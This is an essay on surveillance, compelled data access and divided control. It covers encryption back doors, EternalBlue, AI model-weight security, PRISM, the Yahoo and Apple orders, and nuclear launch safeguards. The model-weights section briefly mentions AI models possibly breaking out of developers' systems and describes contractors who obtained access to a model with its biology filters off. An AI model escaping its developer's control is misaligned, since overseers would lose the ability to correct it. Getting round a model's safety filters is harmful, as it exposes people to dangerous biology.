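These cases bear on the argument over whether companies should be able to decrypt their users' data for investigators. In 2014 and 2015 James Comey, then the FBI's director, warned that investigators were "going dark" because companies were encrypting phones and messages so that even the companies could not read them. Warrants were then of little use, and Comey wanted companies to keep some way of complying with them. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists and security specialists argued that such "exceptional access" would make everyone less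 safe.

Their case was partly technical. Well-designed messaging systems delete each key soon after use, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. A company that has to be able to decrypt old messages for the police cannot delete those keys. Exceptional access also makes software more complicated, which creates more flaws, and flaws are especially hard to find in a feature that has to work in secret.

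The specialists also warned that someone would have to hold the keys or credentials that open everyone's messages, and that whoever stole them would get the same access as the police. They cited Athens and the theft of the OPM's records, which had come to light a few weeks earlier. And if the United States could demand access from a company, so could every other country where it does business, including those that jail journalists.

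Law enforcement officials had several replies. Comey said he wanted a "front door", with clear legal rules, and doubted that engineers had really tried to design one. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, argued in 2017 that the government did not need to hold any keys, because companies could keep their own and already guarded powerful secrets, such as the keys that approve software updates for millions of devices. In 2019 the attorney general, William Barr, asked whether it was reasonable to leave many crimes unsolved so that a product could stop, for example, 99.5 per cent of foreseeable threats instead of 99 per cent.

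Rosenstein's point is stronger than Barr's. Companies protect update keys fairly well, which shows that a valuable secret can be guarded. But a company uses an update key on its own schedule, whereas thousands of police forces would want messages opened every day, so many more people and systems would have to be involved. Barr's figures support his case less than they seem to. Raising protection from 99 to 99.5 per cent halves the number of threats that get through, and if one of those threats is the theft of a master key, it affects every customer at once.

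The three wiretapping cases do not support the warning equally. Athens supports it directly, because the intruders tapped phones through the intercept functions. Defenders of lawful intercept can answer that Vodafone was running only half a system and that the missing half would have exposed the taps, but this answer is weaker for Salt Typhoon, whose victims had intercept systems in regular use. Salt Typhoon's hackers were already inside the networks, though, and officials have not made clear how much of their eavesdropping went through the CALEA equipment. The FBI breach is evidence about the danger of keeping records of wiretap targets in one place. It provides little evidence about built-in access, because any police force that taps phones has to record whose phones it is tapping.

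None of the intruders stole a key to encrypted messages, so all three cases bear on Comey's proposal only by analogy. They still make it hard to believe that a front door would admit only the police, but they cannot show whether solving more crimes would be worth the risk. The US government has itself been divided. After Salt Typhoon, a CISA official urged Americans to use encrypted messaging, while the FBI recommended encryption that is "responsibly managed", meaning that a company can undo it when served with a warrant.

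### EternalBlue

Williams sold hacking tools that an American contractor had developed. A few years earlier, the NSA had lost some of its own, including EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former NSA employees told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, and one of them called the intelligence it brought in "unreal".

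In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April. Many organisations had not yet installed the fix, and two attacks followed within weeks:

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Blamed by the US government on | North Korea | Russian military intelligence |
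| Apparent aim | Ransom | Damage to Ukraine, disguised as ransom |
| Reach | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Ukraine first, then multinational firms |
| Estimated cost | About $4 billion, according to the risk-modelling firm Cyence | More than $10 billion, according to a White House assessment |

WannaCry forced Britain's National Health Service to cancel about 19,000 appointments, although the service was not a target, and the government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million.

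It would be unfair to blame the NSA for all of these losses, because NotPetya also spread in other ways and victims of both attacks could have installed a free update. The totals are also rough, because companies estimate lost business in different ways. But even a tenth of the combined figure would be $1.4 billion, and the NSA's secrecy had left the flaw open for years in hospitals and ports that had nothing to do with its work.

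Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of some of the American military's Tomahawk missiles. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a missile can be fired only once, while North Korea and Russia could each use their own copy of EternalBlue repeatedly. But it also overstates the danger, since nobody can disarm a stolen missile from a distance and Microsoft's fix protected every computer that installed it.

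How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is still unknown. They may have broken in, or an insider may have helped them. Storing the tools more securely might not have been enough to protect them, since using a hacking tool can expose it to the target. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools at least a year before the 2017 leak. Symantec thought the group might have captured them during an NSA attack.

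The other way to limit the loss is to keep fewer flaws secret. American agencies have a process for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through its review, but that figure counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. EternalBlue was so valuable to the NSA, and did so much harm when others used it, because it worked on so many computers.

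Developers can lose control of a tool even if it was never secret. A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defending networks, according to Constantin, and hackers adapted it for attacks. Its developer withdrew the code in October, but the FBI says copies and modified versions still circulate.

### Model weights

Microsoft could fix Windows, but a developer has no comparable remedy once an AI model's weights leak, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Weights can leak without a break-in. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

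Unauthorised use of a model is easier to stop if the weights haven't been stolen, because the company can still cut off access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

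The size of model weights helps the defender. A thief could copy a hypothetical one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the same theft takes nearly 12 days, and someone may notice it. This limit wouldn't protect a list of wiretap targets, which is small enough to copy in moments at either speed.

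Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
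| 3 | Crime syndicates and many insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe likelihoods rather than guarantees, and the top level is the most tentative. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from May 2026, says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

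Developers have adopted the idea, though not always the levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights among the elements shared by 12 companies' policies. In 2025, Google DeepMind's policy recommended roughly level 4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement, but this recommendation does not commit the company to reaching that level in time.

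Anthropic has been unusually frank about the limits of its security. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company said its protections were meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers with several undiscovered flaws to exploit. Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. Its measures include limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. It withheld the known weaknesses of six of its ten listed controls, which is sensible because spies could use them, but leaves outsiders unable to judge how good the controls are.

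The company had already made a large effort by then. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company decided in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It did this partly because its newest models had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to target. Anthropic also had to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, a danger the five levels were not designed to measure because they rank human attackers.

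On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at level 3 or just below it. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that this came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but it hardly affects the main conclusion, because Anthropic had already said in August that it could not stop the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another 2026 assessment, also puts the leading companies at about level 3.

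Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such measures could slow the companies' research. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals, which is one argument for the government to require them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, favours such a requirement.

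Protecting the weights would not protect the research ideas behind them. In a later report, RAND extends the five levels to these ideas and finds them harder to protect than weights, but does not consider the problem hopeless.

How hard anyone will try to steal a model depends on what else is available. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Theft is less attractive if a thief can download a model that is nearly as good. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* makes the disputable claim that GLM 5.3, an openly available model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If so, a spy service would gain little by stealing Mythos 5. A central authority's weights become more worth stealing as its lead over everyone else grows.

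## Technology firms compelled to hand over centralised data

A government can order a company on its territory to hand over data, so it does not need to hack the company or bribe its staff. Spy agencies and police forces use such orders, and the opposing side in a lawsuit can do the same with a judge's help. How well the company's users are protected depends on who has to approve the order, whether the company may talk about it, and what the recipient can do with the data.

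### PRISM, step by step

PRISM is the programme through which the NSA collects messages from American internet companies. The public learned of it in June 2013, when NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Its legal basis is now Section 702, the law on collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. For example, an NSA analyst might suspect that an engineer overseas who uses an American email service is buying missile parts for a hostile government.

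The legal authority exists before the analyst has heard of the engineer. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court what kinds of information they want to collect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists four: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the international drug trade. The judges review these categories and the agencies' rules for choosing targets and for searching and sharing what they collect. They do not approve individual targets, so no judge reviews the evidence about the engineer. The analyst must record why the engineer is probably a foreigner abroad with relevant information, and Justice Department lawyers check the decision later.

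The government serves the email company with a directive, a written order to assist with the collection. The FBI then sends the company the engineer's email address on the NSA's behalf. As Just Security explains, the company must hand over messages sent to or from that address until the government withdraws the request. The company has to keep this secret, so it cannot warn the engineer. It can challenge the directive in the surveillance court and then in a special appeal court. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and if it still refuses, it is in contempt.

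The engineer also writes to a cousin in Ohio. Nobody has targeted the cousin, but the agencies now hold the cousin's side of the correspondence and can search for it later without a warrant. The FBI can see unedited messages only from targets connected with its own national security investigations, who made up about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025, or some 10,600. In 2024 Congress also let the agencies use the messages for more purposes, adding drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and requiring that at least one agency be able to search the material when foreigners apply to travel to the United States. An email collected in the search for missile parts could therefore count against one of the engineer's friends who applies for a visa.

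### Yahoo's challenge

Yahoo received its first directives in 2007 under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. It refused to comply, arguing that the surveillance violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. On 25 April 2008 the surveillance court ruled against it.

Yahoo's lawyers say in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that they could not read the ruling until 29 April, and could not take notes when they did. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer the same day. Yahoo asked the court to suspend the order while it appealed. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, secret until 2014, asked the judge to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day if the court refused the suspension and Yahoo did not start complying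 within 24 hours. The fine would double every week. At the minimum rate, it would total $1.75 million in the first week and $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1) after n weeks.

| Week | Daily fine | Total by the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $26 million |
| 8 | $32 million | $446 million |
| 12 | $512 million | $7.2 billion |

The court refused the suspension on 9 May, and Yahoo (2014) reported in a filing, later made public, that it had begun complying on 12 May. The appeal court ruled against the company on 22 August, about 15 weeks after the refusal. Yahoo, whose revenue for the whole of 2008 was $7.2 billion, could not have held out that long.

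The court never imposed the fine. The Justice Department later defended the request in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, pointing out that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had argued its case, lost and still refused to comply. Courts ordinarily punish people who defy them, but an appeal is of limited use to customers if the company has to hand over their messages before a court hears it.

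Yahoo's lawyers also had to argue against evidence they could not see. The director of national intelligence told the court that a delay "could cause great harm to the United States", and the company learned of this statement only in 2014. It had also never seen an earlier ruling on how the government chose its targets. This made it hard for Yahoo to dispute the assurance that the government kept no database of Americans' messages collected incidentally. ZwillGen is not a neutral source on its own case, but the declassified documents support its account of the secrecy and the deadlines.

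Yahoo did win one argument, that it could object on behalf of its customers. The customers did not know about the surveillance, so if the courts had accepted the government's claim that Yahoo could not object for them, nobody could have challenged a directive until prosecutors used the messages against someone. Georgetown Law's summary of the April ruling confirms that companies may raise their customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

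In January 2009 the appeal court published a censored version of its opinion. The government did not allow Yahoo to identify itself as the company in the case until June 2013, after Snowden's leaks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Meanwhile, with the court's permission, officials had shown documents from the case to other technology firms to persuade them to hand over data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

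### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law's transition rules keep existing court approvals and directives in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court gave its latest approval on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center reckons that collection can continue until March 2027. Companies can still challenge directives, and the court can hold companies in contempt.

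In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that nobody had yet tested this arrangement in court. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on the programme, believes the surveillance court settled the matter in 2008. The Protect America Act had lapsed before the court ruled in Yahoo's case, but the judge held that the directives issued under it remained in force. The ruling is a good precedent for the government, though the appeal court upheld it without discussing this point, and the two laws are worded slightly differently.

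Once the approvals run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would be a large change, since in 2025 the agencies had 606 targets under such orders and 349,823 under Section 702, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

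Congress let the law lapse after objections from both parties. Some Republicans wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the material for Americans. Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, who had run a housing agency, as acting intelligence director. On 17 June, five days after the law expired, Trump made renewal harder by saying he would not approve it unless Congress also passed an unrelated election law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore the law before the new Congress met in January. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

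### Handing over stored data: the ChatGPT logs

Under Section 702, companies hand over the messages of people the government has already chosen. Other orders can require a company to search everyone's data for an unknown suspect, change its product, or give up control over how a customer uses its technology. Even an order to hand over stored data can affect millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

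*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of copying articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might show ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The order covered most individual users but not companies with enterprise accounts. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September, after more than four months in which OpenAI had to store, against its wishes, conversations that users had deleted, including any about private matters such as a divorce or an illness.

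The newspaper's lawyers also asked for past conversations, at first 120 million of them, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only what was relevant, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. The company said that more than 99.99 per cent of them were irrelevant to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were relevant. The judges replied that conversations containing no *Times* articles also mattered, because they could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

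ChatGPT's users had some protection that PRISM's targets lack. OpenAI could tell them about the order and dispute it in public, and the newspaper's lawyers had to keep the conversations confidential. But removing names does not hide the identity of someone who has typed in their job, home town and medical history. And because a private company demanded the data, limits on police and spies would not have helped.

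### Searching everyone's data: Chatrie

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police learned little from witnesses and security cameras except that he seemed to have been talking on a mobile phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. At the time, Google stored the locations of people who had switched on a feature called Location History, recording where their phones were about every two minutes.

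The syllabus, or official summary, of the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) sets out the three stages of the search. Google first supplied anonymous data on the 19 phones that were within 150 metres of the credit union in the half hour before or after the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google gave them two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the area. The police then chose three and received the owners' names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential district straight afterwards.

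The police usually start with a suspect and ask a judge for permission to search that person's belongings. Here they had no suspect, and Google had to check the records of hundreds of millions of users to answer their request. This method can cast suspicion on the wrong person. In 2020 Google told Zachary McCoy, who lived in Florida, that the police wanted his data. He had cycled past a house three times on the day someone burgled it. The police dropped their request after he hired a lawyer.

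A federal appeal court held that obtaining Chatrie's data was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because he had voluntarily shared it with Google and it covered only two hours. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026) reported that Justice Elena Kagan compared location records to private emails, photographs and documents. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, points out that the ruling does not ban police from obtaining geofence data. The Fourth Amendment now applies when they request it.

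Google says it received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. It has since moved location histories onto users' phones, so it can no longer answer most such requests. Phone companies and app makers still hold records that police can search in a similar way.

### Changing a product: the orders to Apple

The British government wanted data that Apple could not hand over in readable form, because Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts customers' online backups with keys that only the customers hold. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly issued Apple a technical capability notice. This is an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to provide data when an agency has a warrant. *The Washington Post* reported in February that the order applied to customers worldwide.

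A minister issues such a notice, and a senior judge serving as a commissioner must approve it. The company may ask for a review, but a 2024 amendment bars it from making changes during the review that would reduce its ability to provide data. It is not allowed to disclose that the notice exists. Apple never confirmed receiving one, but on 21 February it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Apple keeps the keys to ordinary backups, so it can open them when it receives a warrant. British customers lost the strongest protection even if the police had no interest in them.

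Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025, without confirming whether the newspaper reports were accurate. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' backups. Apple said then that it still could not offer the feature in Britain.

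Without leaks and American pressure, the worldwide order might have stayed in force, and its targets might never have heard of it. A company's ability to resist depends partly on which governments support it. Most countries that want the same access have less influence over the United States than Britain does, but a country with a large market, such as China or India, could threaten to exclude the company from it.

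### Giving up control over use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

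The government chose the second course. A supply-chain designation bars the Pentagon from using a company's products and limits Pentagon contractors' use of them. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had issued parallel designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

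The designation compels Anthropic only in a loose sense, because the company can keep its model and the limits on it if it accepts the loss of business. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been closer to the demands on Yahoo and Apple. The financial pressure can still make a firm comply, particularly one with fewer other customers.

The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that could change its model during a war would hold power over the army using it. Anthropic replied that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that choose their own targets, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with data about Americans. If Anthropic is right, a rule against unlawful use would still permit some abuse. Congress could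 settle the matter by deciding what the armed forces may do with AI, without requiring people to trust either the company or the Pentagon.

### China's National Intelligence Law

American officials who object to Chinese technology often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. The article requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for such help. Anyone who obstructs their work may face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

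Scholars disagree about how far this duty extends. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, argued in 2017 that the law had turned a duty to help defend the state against spies into one that could include helping its own spies. Jeremy Daum, who runs the site China Law Translate, thinks foreign commentators read too much into Article 7. The article is a general statement with no enforcement procedure, and other articles require the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, obtained a legal opinion in 2018 that the law did not force it to install back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly mattered, because no Chinese company could count on the courts to support it against the security services.

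Daum and Clarke both doubt that Article 7 is the best guide to what a Chinese company would have to do, since the state has more specific laws and many informal ways of applying pressure. The Data Security Law of 2021, for instance, requires organisations to cooperate when security agencies collect data. If Clarke is right, repealing Article 7 would make little difference.

The main difference from the United States is therefore what a company can do about an order. Yahoo lost, but it argued its case before judges who could have ruled against the government, and it eventually published the documents. No Chinese technology company is known to have challenged an intelligence request in court. This difference may reassure foreign customers less than Americans, because the warrant requirement that some members of Congress want would protect only Americans. An agency could still search for a Brazilian's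 messages without a warrant.

### Forged emergency requests

Someone who impersonates the police can exploit the same channel. American law allows a company to disclose customers' data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Such disclosure is voluntary, but an employee has little time to check and a strong reason to cooperate when a message from a police address says that a kidnapper will kill a child within the hour.

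The criminals first need an email account that belongs to a police force, and they often buy a stolen password for one. They then copy the wording of a genuine request, name their target and invent an emergency. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who did this in 2021. Some hackers used the information to harass people, or to blackmail women and children into sending sexual images. Nicholas Ceraolo, an American, used a Bangladeshi police officer's email account to get details about a user of a social network. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

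Meta received 21,700 emergency requests in the first half of 2021, about 120 a day, and provided at least some data in 77 per cent of cases. Most of these requests were presumably genuine, and people would die if companies refused them all. But the United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control of an email account in a given year, criminals could expect to have about 18 accounts from which to send forged requests. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were increasingly offering this kind of access for sale. Phoning the officer back on a number the company already holds would stop many forgeries, but would delay the response by a few minutes.

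### What transparency reports leave out

Meta's figures come from a transparency report, a regular account of how many demands a company has received and how often it has complied. Governments publish similar reports. Both kinds are useful for tracking trends, such as the 20 per cent rise in Section 702 targets between 2024 and 2025, but they contain much less information about how many people an order affects.

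ODNI's total of 349,823 includes the targets but not the people who write to them. If each target exchanged messages with 20 people who were in contact with no other target, the agencies would have collected messages from nearly seven million others. The real number could be far higher or lower. The government has never published an estimate of how many of these other people are Americans.

A company's count of orders can also hide large differences in scale. A geofence warrant counts as one request, even though Google had to search the records of hundreds of millions of people to answer it. A demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations can also appear as one request, or not at all in a report that covers only government requests. American companies are allowed to publish the number of national security orders they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, and after a delay. Apple could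 not have listed the British notice without breaking the law.

Reports of legal demands omit data that agencies buy. Schneier observes in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* that companies share data with the government both as a paid service and in response to legal demands. A police force that buys location records from a data broker may learn much the same as it would from a geofence warrant, but the purchase isn't counted as a legal demand. Companies also count a successful forged request as genuine, at least until they discover the fraud.

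### The case for and against compulsion

Compelling firms to hand over data can help solve serious crimes. The robber in the Chatrie case remained at large until the police saw Google's data. If companies could refuse, their managers would decide which investigations deserved help, and could protect a friend or a valuable customer. A court order leaves that decision to someone with no stake in the company's profits. Similar reasoning applies if a private firm controls a dangerous technology, because its owners may be as capable of abusing it as any official.

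The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board credit Section 702 with helping to prevent an attack on a concert in Europe and to bring hostages home. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, contained information that the NSA had collected under the programme. The agencies might have learned some of this in other ways, and outsiders cannot check the classified examples. The staff published their report when the Board had only one member, and the Board did not vote on it. Still, the agencies would probably lose a good deal if they had to seek individual orders for 350,000 foreigners.

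The surveillance court works in secret, but it does restrain the government. It has often made the government change its procedures, and in January 2025 it refused an application to use one surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause. Since 2024, at least one outside lawyer has had to take part in the court's annual review of Section 702, and can argue against the government. But that review covers rules and categories, and no judge can correct a mistaken choice of target that never comes before the court. In 2025, prosecutors gave notice in only six criminal cases that they intended to use certain evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance, so few people get the chance to contest it.

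The Board argued in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for repressing dissent, since agencies may not target Americans or deliberately collect purely domestic messages. These rules limit what a hostile president could do under the law, but they give less protection to people who correspond with foreigners, and FBI staff have already improperly searched the collected material for protesters. The rules also work only if officials obey them. Schneier argues that American agencies used to largely follow the laws on sharing and combining government databases, but no longer seem to under the second Trump administration.

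The votes on Section 702 show how much opinions of a surveillance power can depend on who holds it. Most House Democrats voted to renew the law in 2024, under President Biden. In June 2026 all but seven opposed even a short extension, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said it was irresponsible to expect Americans to trust Trump, Pulte and the FBI's director with their privacy. Voting against renewal did not delete the messages that the agencies had already collected under Biden.

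## Dividing authority and overseeing it

A country that decides it needs a central authority can still stop anyone inside that authority from acting alone. Under k-of-n control, at least k of n keyholders must agree before an action can happen. Courts, inspectors and whistleblowers can also examine and report what the keyholders did. These safeguards all involve more people, which takes time and increases the number who could leak any secrets the authority has.

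### Two keys and a code

The American officers who control Minuteman nuclear missiles work in pairs in underground launch centres. When a launch order arrives, both officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. They then turn two launch keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Five pairs share control of a squadron's missiles, and two pairs must turn their keys before anything launches. So no officer or pair can launch alone, but two pairs can launch even if the other three refuse.

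Launch keys do little to stop someone who steals a bomb from using it. The United States relies on the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon itself, to prevent that. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin traces its history in a set of slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). In the 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe because it could not station enough troops there to stop a Soviet invasion. American officials did not fully trust the host countries, some of which, such as Greece and Turkey, were bitter enemies of each other. President Kennedy's order of June 1962, transcribed in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO".

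American generals resented the suggestion that anyone needed to lock weapons in their care, and feared that the locks would fail in a war. *When your security is too secure* says that many also distrusted Kennedy and thought the order showed that he distrusted them. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could move a locked weapon closer to the front without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use it. Kennedy's order was about foreign bases, but some Americans also caused concern. Bellovin quotes an officer who feared that his own superior, General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command, was "not stable" and could launch the bombers and missiles under certain conditions.

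The design of the locks is secret, but Bellovin has worked out some of the principles from published documents. Recent codes have six or twelve digits, and a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. If it allowed ten, for example, a thief guessing a six-digit code would have a one-in-100,000 chance of success. A separate device guards against accidents by responding only to a particular 24-bit signal that a fire or crash is very unlikely to produce. The signal is not secret, since this device is not meant to prevent deliberate use.

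The locks spread slowly. In 1974 some American nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none, and that year the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over the weapons. The United States had offered the lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but Soviet officials preferred to have the army, the KGB and a political officer watch one another.

### The always/never dilemma

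A lock that stops an unauthorised nuclear launch can also delay or prevent an authorised one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, so that an enemy expects retaliation even after a surprise attack, but never otherwise.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote that the Strategic Air Command once set the missiles' launch code to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused permissive action links with "use control systems", a related safeguard, though Bellovin's own slides repeat the claim about the zeros. If Blair's claim is true, the officers installed the lock as ordered but made it useless by choosing that code.

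Leaders can also make retaliation more certain by letting more people order it. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. An enemy then gains less by killing the president, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake or on purpose. The Soviet Perimeter system, in service from 1985, can send launch orders after its sensors detect a nuclear attack, even if the attack has killed the commanders. It depends on fewer people but requires more trust in the sensors.

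The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, concluded that the American military met these demands less well than people thought during the Cold War, but better than anyone should have expected.

### The president's sole authority

None of these keys and codes restrains the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) begins its history of this "sole authority" with Harry Truman, who at first had little say. He learned of the atomic bomb only after taking office in April 1945, from a memo written on the assumption that the United States would use it on Japan. Truman did not initiate the order to drop it, which General Groves drafted and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved. After the bombing of Nagasaki, he told the military not to drop another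 atomic bomb without his express permission.

Presidential control therefore began as a restraint on the generals. A 1948 policy document formalised it, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to belong to the president, who had the power only because of history.

To order a launch, the president chooses a plan from a briefcase carried by a military aide and confirms their identity with a code from a small card. Officers at the Pentagon then send the order to the crews. People check at each stage that the order is genuine, but nobody has to agree that it is wise, and the defence secretary has no veto. The two-person rule therefore guards against launches the president hasn't ordered, but not against an unwise order from the president.

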